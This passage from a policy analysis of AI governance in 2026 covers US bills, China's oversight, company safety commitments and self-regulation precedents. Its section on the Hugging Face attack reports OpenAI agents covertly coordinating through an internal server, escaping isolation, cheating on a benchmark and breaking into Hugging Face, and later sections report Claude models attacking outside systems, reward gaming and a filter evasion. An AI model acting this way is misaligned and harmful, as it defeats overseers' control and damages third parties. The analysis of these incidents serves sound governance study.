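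At the same meeting, officials and companies discussed AI companies' recent discoveries affecting cryptography, the mathematics that protects private data. They repeated the government's view that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That week the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards, in response to what Hashim and colleagues described as new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials again relied on companies to tell them what the latest models could do.

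### Congress after the election

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, members of both parties supported giving the government power to block AI models. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have let the government stop the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two of the three senators leading the talks were Republicans: Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee in charge. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and imposed a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The negotiators were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

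The Democrats then won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. About two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus that plans to write bills and brief Congress quickly after incidents.

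Hashim and colleagues describe three serious proposals that were under consideration by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards; audits where AI helps to build new models |
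| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, tests before internal use, limits on the pace of development, and liability for harm to third parties |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to codifying companies' own safety standards. Companies would face outside checks and a possible block, but no federal standard would replace their own. The MONITOR Act would take the final decision on release away from companies.

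Of these interventions, the SAFE AI Act would replace the most of companies' own safety governance. The state laws and the European code let each company set its own danger thresholds, but under this bill the government would set the standards. Government evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally, the stage at which outsiders currently know least. The regulator could require a company to "specify ... and adhere to" limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and to keep a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The word "specify" suggests that companies might draft the limits themselves, in which case their staff would still influence what the law required.

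Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed it in July 2027, most of the rules would apply from January 2029. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. Meanwhile, the government could stop a model, but it would have to judge the danger largely without the evaluators and standards that the bill is supposed to provide.

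None of this is law, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January must start again. Senate Democrats would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, so supporters would have to win over at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more House members. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who helped write the original FRONTIER Act, has not signed on to the new version.

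The September talks suggest that more Republicans might accept a federal power to block models, perhaps in return for overriding state laws. This trade could leave the companies with fewer legal duties overall if the government rarely used its new power.

### Steering without ownership in China

China controls its AI companies more closely than the United States does, but it has not needed to own them. Companies must register their models, and officials influence them through security reviews, data rules, public purchasing and access to computing power. The Cairo Review argues that these tools make seizure largely unnecessary. Seizure could also drive away the engineers and founders who make the private companies successful, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the importance of private firms to the economy. The state claims final authority over military AI, however, and would not tolerate a veto like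 the one Anthropic tried to keep. But The Cairo Review found no evidence that the leading Chinese labs were deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic had placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. China is therefore good evidence that a state can use the lower rungs of the ladder to replace many company decisions with its own, without a crisis or a takeover.

### How the forecasts have fared

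| US intervention in 2026 | Legal basis | Highest rung | Effect on companies' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" clause, January | The Pentagon's control over its contracts | Direction of operations | Replaces suppliers' contractual limits on lawful military use |
| Action against Anthropic, February and March | A presidential directive and two procurement laws; the courts have upheld only the designation under the 2018 law | Direction of operations, attempted | Punishes a rule that Anthropic has kept |
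| Testing order, June | Executive order, voluntary for companies | Testing before release | Adds government tests to the company's own |
| Fable 5 restriction, June | Unclear | Power to block | Temporarily overrides Anthropic's release decision |
| Accord and deadlines, September to December | None | Reporting, at most | Copies company practices |

The US government paid attention to frontier AI in 2026, but no federal law yet requires tests for deception. Matthew Barnett forecast that the country would probably require sensible ones before 2035, which leaves eight years. The accord's promised controls are a step in that direction because they are meant to monitor whether models behave as intended, but the companies themselves will design them. Voters' interest and the new bills fit Barnett's broader claim that rules get stricter as AI becomes more important.

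Cheng and Katzke's "soft nationalization" most closely matches what the government has done. It has used contracts, informal pressure and voluntary agreements much as they predicted. But the administration has not announced any of the stronger controls on their list, such as compulsory approval for large training runs or a special share with a veto. Government ownership has only been discussed, including in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

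There is little sign of the state project that Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast for 2027 or 2028. The leading companies remain separate, and the Pentagon spent the year removing Anthropic's model, one of the best, from its systems because of a contract clause. A government that expected to have to unite the country's AI researchers soon would have had good reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. But some agencies kept working with the company on Mythos, and a project could still begin quickly after a crisis.

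Seth Herd's argument that a company can't refuse the state has been tested most directly. Officials gave Anthropic a demand and a deadline. Anthropic refused, and nine months later it still had its red lines and most of its customers. However, the government didn't act on its strongest legal threat, and it had other suppliers. If Claude had been the only model that could do the job, the Pentagon would have had a much stronger reason to compel Anthropic.

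The government overruled Anthropic twice, in opposite directions. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, while the officials who had Fable 5 restricted wanted more. So it isn't safe to assume that when a government displaces a company's rule, the new rule will be stricter. The displacement argument doesn't depend on that assumption if it claims only that company rules will lose their effect. But anyone who concludes from it that she can stop worrying about those rules is assuming that the government's will be stricter.

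A single probability of government takeover is also too crude, because federal intervention in 2026 affected some company decisions and not others. The Pentagon, rather than the company, now decides which lawful uses the military may make of a model it buys. Officials have also interfered with one public release. But no federal intervention in 2026 took over a company's decisions about whether to train a model, which dangers to look for during training, or when its own staff could start using the model.

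## Whether company commitments held when they were tested

Governments have left some decisions to AI companies, and the companies' safety rules affect those decisions only if the companies follow the rules even when doing so is expensive. If they don't, their safety governance matters less than people think, even if governments never step in.

### OpenAI's board crisis

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

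The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff. Many employees expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The crisis is good evidence that a board can't overrule an executive when the employees side with him. It is weaker evidence about safety rules, because a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the company concluded that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because they were worried about the safety of OpenAI's products.

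### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

In the same year, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the sixteen companies had kept their commitments.

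They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had kept that part of the promise. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%; the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, had the six highest scores.

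The companies did worst on the three questions about protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero means only that a company published no adequate evidence. It may guard its weights well and keep the details secret, which is often sensible. Some of the sixteen companies hardly develop models at all. A high score is hard to interpret too, because companies got full credit for things they would have done anyway. OpenAI scored highest on evidence from 2024, but in 2026 its agents escaped from their test environment and attacked another company.

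Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the commitments, which were vague and which nobody was responsible for checking. They suggested that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, stating what they had done about each one and what they had changed because of it. The White House Accord of 2026 at least has dates and outside auditors, but it has no penalties.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

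None of the White House commitments required a company to stop building a model. Anthropic's original promise to pause did require this, but the company withdrew it in February 2026. Anthropic argued in its new policy that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

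This may well be true, but any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can say the same. If five companies each refuse to pause because the other four won't, nobody pauses, even if all five would have accepted a pause that bound everyone. Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is better than quietly breaking it. But a company has the strongest reason to withdraw a promise to stop just before it would have to keep it, which is also when other people most need the promise.

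### What it costs to be careful

Safeguards take computing power, staff and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power for something else.

Suppose two companies start with equally capable models, the length of task their models can complete doubles every four months, and safeguards slow one company down by 10%. After two years, the faster company has had 6 doublings and the careful one 5.4, so the faster company's models can complete tasks about 1.5 times as long (2^0.6). The careful company is 2.4 months behind, which matters because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

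The gap may also widen by itself, because better models attract customers and investors, and a company that uses its models for research can improve the next ones faster. Some people in effective altruism conclude that if researchers show that models need another safeguard, careful companies will adopt it and slow down, careless ones will ignore it, and the company in the lead will be a more reckless one than if the research had not been done. They therefore think safety researchers need laws that make every company adopt the safeguards researchers discover.

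This argument's weakest assumption is that safety always slows a company down. Customers don't want agents that break into other people's computers, and researchers may leave a company they consider dangerous. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. Luck matters too, since one good idea can be worth more than 2.4 months. Companies probably face the most competitive pressure to skip safeguards that bring no commercial benefit and whose absence outsiders wouldn't notice, such as an expensive extra test for deception.

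### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without penalties, and researchers measured the result. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

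The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on pollution, much as AI companies' frameworks let each company choose its own danger thresholds. Every year each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

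In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used a federal register in which factories must report their toxic emissions to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each factory with others of similar size that made similar products.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. It may have attracted them because outsiders found it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all had signed the same codes. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox looked only at what changed as companies joined or left, they found no significant effect in either direction, so they were cautious about saying the programme had done harm.

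The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox thought the programme might have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. Members might also have reported their early emissions more honestly, making them look dirtier than they were compared with non-members. Lenox mainly credited public pressure and greater efficiency for the industry's progress, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

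Nuclear power companies had a similar association, and by one scholar's account it greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Nuclear companies also competed less with one another, so a company had less to lose by being careful. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge what companies are doing.

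Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verified. Andrew King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report had said his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He also found that effective programmes tend to rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on third parties to check compliance.

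The AI industry has no equivalent of the emissions register, so Wang and colleagues had to score companies on what the companies chose to publish. A failure as clear as the one King and Lenox found could therefore go unnoticed for years.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The main evidence on the other side comes from the summer of 2026, when companies stopped some of their own work after their safeguards failed. The worst failure was OpenAI's, which the company described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

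In May OpenAI began training several research models it didn't plan to release. For many tasks it intended to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but it let them fetch software from an internal server. On 12 May one agent left a note on that server asking the others for a missing file, and the agents gradually began using the server as a message board. Two weeks later an agent got the server to connect to the internet on its behalf. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents moving through the network, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

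On 4 July the agents sent so much traffic that the server failed. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. The people in charge did not know that the agents had been talking to one another. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed were among these. They soon found a way to produce the answers by cheating, but thought the scoring program might detect it. So they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the program worked, and did most of the damage between 11 and 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that about 1,200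 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and some 700 took part in the attack. A few refused because they thought it was wrong. The break-in was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not make the check the agents were worried about.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and did not discover until 20 July that its agents were responsible.

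OpenAI was already using monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore had much of the technology it needed, but no rule requiring its use in the riskiest tests. It has since started writing clearer rules about when staff must report a concern, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

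### The decisions to slow down

After the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let the work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and early signs that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerous. It did not identify any rule that required the two-week pause or anyone who ordered it. It called the cost of tightening security "great" but gave no figure.

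Outsiders could check only part of this. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, using about 1,300 transcripts. They did not report whether OpenAI had really stopped the training it said it had.

OpenAI's Astra model is a better test of a written rule. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattack in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its models over such a danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release.

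The framework thus delayed parts of Astra's development for 25 days. But OpenAI had set the threshold, run the tests and judged its own safeguards, and it was rewriting the framework at the same time. One of its tests imitated the situation that led to the Hugging Face attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it shows only that Astra behaved well in a test OpenAI designed to catch a failure it already knew about.

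Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems. An evaluation company had left the internet connected by mistake, while the instructions told Claude that it was offline. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. On 31 August Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two statements may be consistent, because the training pause covered only some environments, but the public learnt of it only after most of the training had resumed.

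Anthropic did not say that its safety policy had required any of this, so managers seem to have made the decision. The company also hired METR to investigate the incidents. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It took back part of its original explanation, that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. Claude had repeatedly said it thought so, but it had ignored a great deal of evidence that they were real. Outside review had therefore improved the company's account before METR published any findings, but METR's task did not include confirming the pauses.

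The most expensive decision may have been OpenAI's in September. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. The evidence for that reason comes from inside the company, and no outside evaluator is known to have checked it.

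Anthropic's decision in late November to delay its next model differs from these earlier pauses because the company announced the delay in advance and, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. METR has access to Anthropic's systems, so it should also be able to tell if a large training run starts early.

| Decision in 2026 | What led to it | How long | Known cost | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
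| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Management's judgment after the attack and early Astra tests | Two weeks | Delay; no figure given | Of the agents' behaviour, but not of the pause |
| OpenAI slows Astra | Critical threshold in its framework | 25 days until it judged its safeguards sufficient | Later release | None published of the decision |
| Anthropic stops outside hacking tests and pauses riskier training environments | Management's judgment after break-ins | Several weeks for most training | No figure given | METR to study the break-ins |
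| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in its own tests | Open-ended when reported | The planned October release | None known |
| Anthropic postpones its next model | Amodei's plan to slow development | About six weeks | A real disadvantage, according to Amodei | Possible through METR's access |

Only the Astra delay clearly followed from a rule the company had already written. Anthropic had no obligation to pause by then but paused anyway, so a written promise was a poor guide to what it would do. The pause reflects well on Anthropic's managers, but outsiders can't rely on their judgment as they could on a rule, because managers can change their minds or be replaced. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across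 the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Would they have paused without a state?

The companies made all these decisions under pressure. OpenAI could not have kept the attack quiet, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that in early August the White House was drafting a process for reviewing new models and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The subpoena can't have caused OpenAI's pause, which the company had already announced, but any competent lawyer would have expected legal action of this kind.

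Investors and the public were watching too. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars each. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Companies that restrained themselves just enough to prevent a stricter law would have behaved much like companies that were sincerely worried.

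A rough calculation suggests that a pause under such pressure is weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose a company that sincerely cares about safety would pause after an attack like this 90% of the time, and a company that only fears the state would do so 80% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should become only 53% confident that the company is sincere (0.9 ÷ 1.7). A sacrifice the company made before any scandal would be much better evidence. If a sincere company had a 50% chance of making it and a company that only fears the state had a 20% chance, someone starting from the same even odds should become 71% confident (0.5 ÷ 0.7).

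Anthropic reports a few such decisions, all made before it discovered the break-ins. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. The same month it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

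These decisions fit the view that Anthropic would be careful without a government watching, but they also helped its business. A model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product, and better security protects the company's most valuable property. The Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic only weeks before the April changes, so the company was under some government pressure at the time. The public knows about the decisions only because Anthropic described them months later, when it had good reason to show how careful it had been.

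Some of the pressure came from the companies' own staff. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary, and Nolan reported that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result. OpenAI had also lost several senior safety staff. Its employees had helped to defeat the board in 2023, and in 2026 many of the people the companies most needed to keep wanted more caution. Even without a government, a company would have to worry about its staff and customers. But the signatories asked for government help, which suggests that they did not expect their employers to slow down enough on their own.

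Government threats may explain why a company acted, but not what it chose to do. No official told OpenAI which training runs to stop or how to test whether they could safely restart. Its staff made those choices, using monitors and security rules they were partly inventing at the time. In the nuclear industry, too, the companies' association did much of the inspecting, while the threat came from the regulator.

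### How to tell the two causes apart

Records from the time would be the best evidence of whether the two-week pause came from real concern about safety. If the people who ordered it wrote mainly about what the agents might do next, that would suggest it did, and if they wrote mainly about Congress, that would suggest it didn't. California's lawsuit could uncover some of these messages. Evaluators inside the companies could also look for them, if the companies let them read internal messages.

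How companies behave when the threat of government action recedes, for example if the bills in Congress fail, would also be useful evidence. OpenAI's monitoring will still use about 20% of the computing power it covers. If the company keeps up the monitoring when no law seems likely and no recent accident is in the news, fear of the state was probably not the main reason for it. If it quietly exempts more and more of its work, the threat probably mattered a great deal. Outsiders can't see the exemptions, so they would need regular figures on how much of each company's work its monitors cover.

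Researchers could also compare companies, as King and Lenox did. Every developer would have to report the same things, such as how often its models tried to escape a test environment and how often staff stopped a run as a result. Researchers could then check whether companies with strict written rules, or companies facing lawsuits, stop runs more often than others after similar warnings. The statistics would be weak with only a handful of leading developers, but each company has many training runs, so an outside evaluator could take a random sample of serious alerts that never became public and check how staff responded to each.
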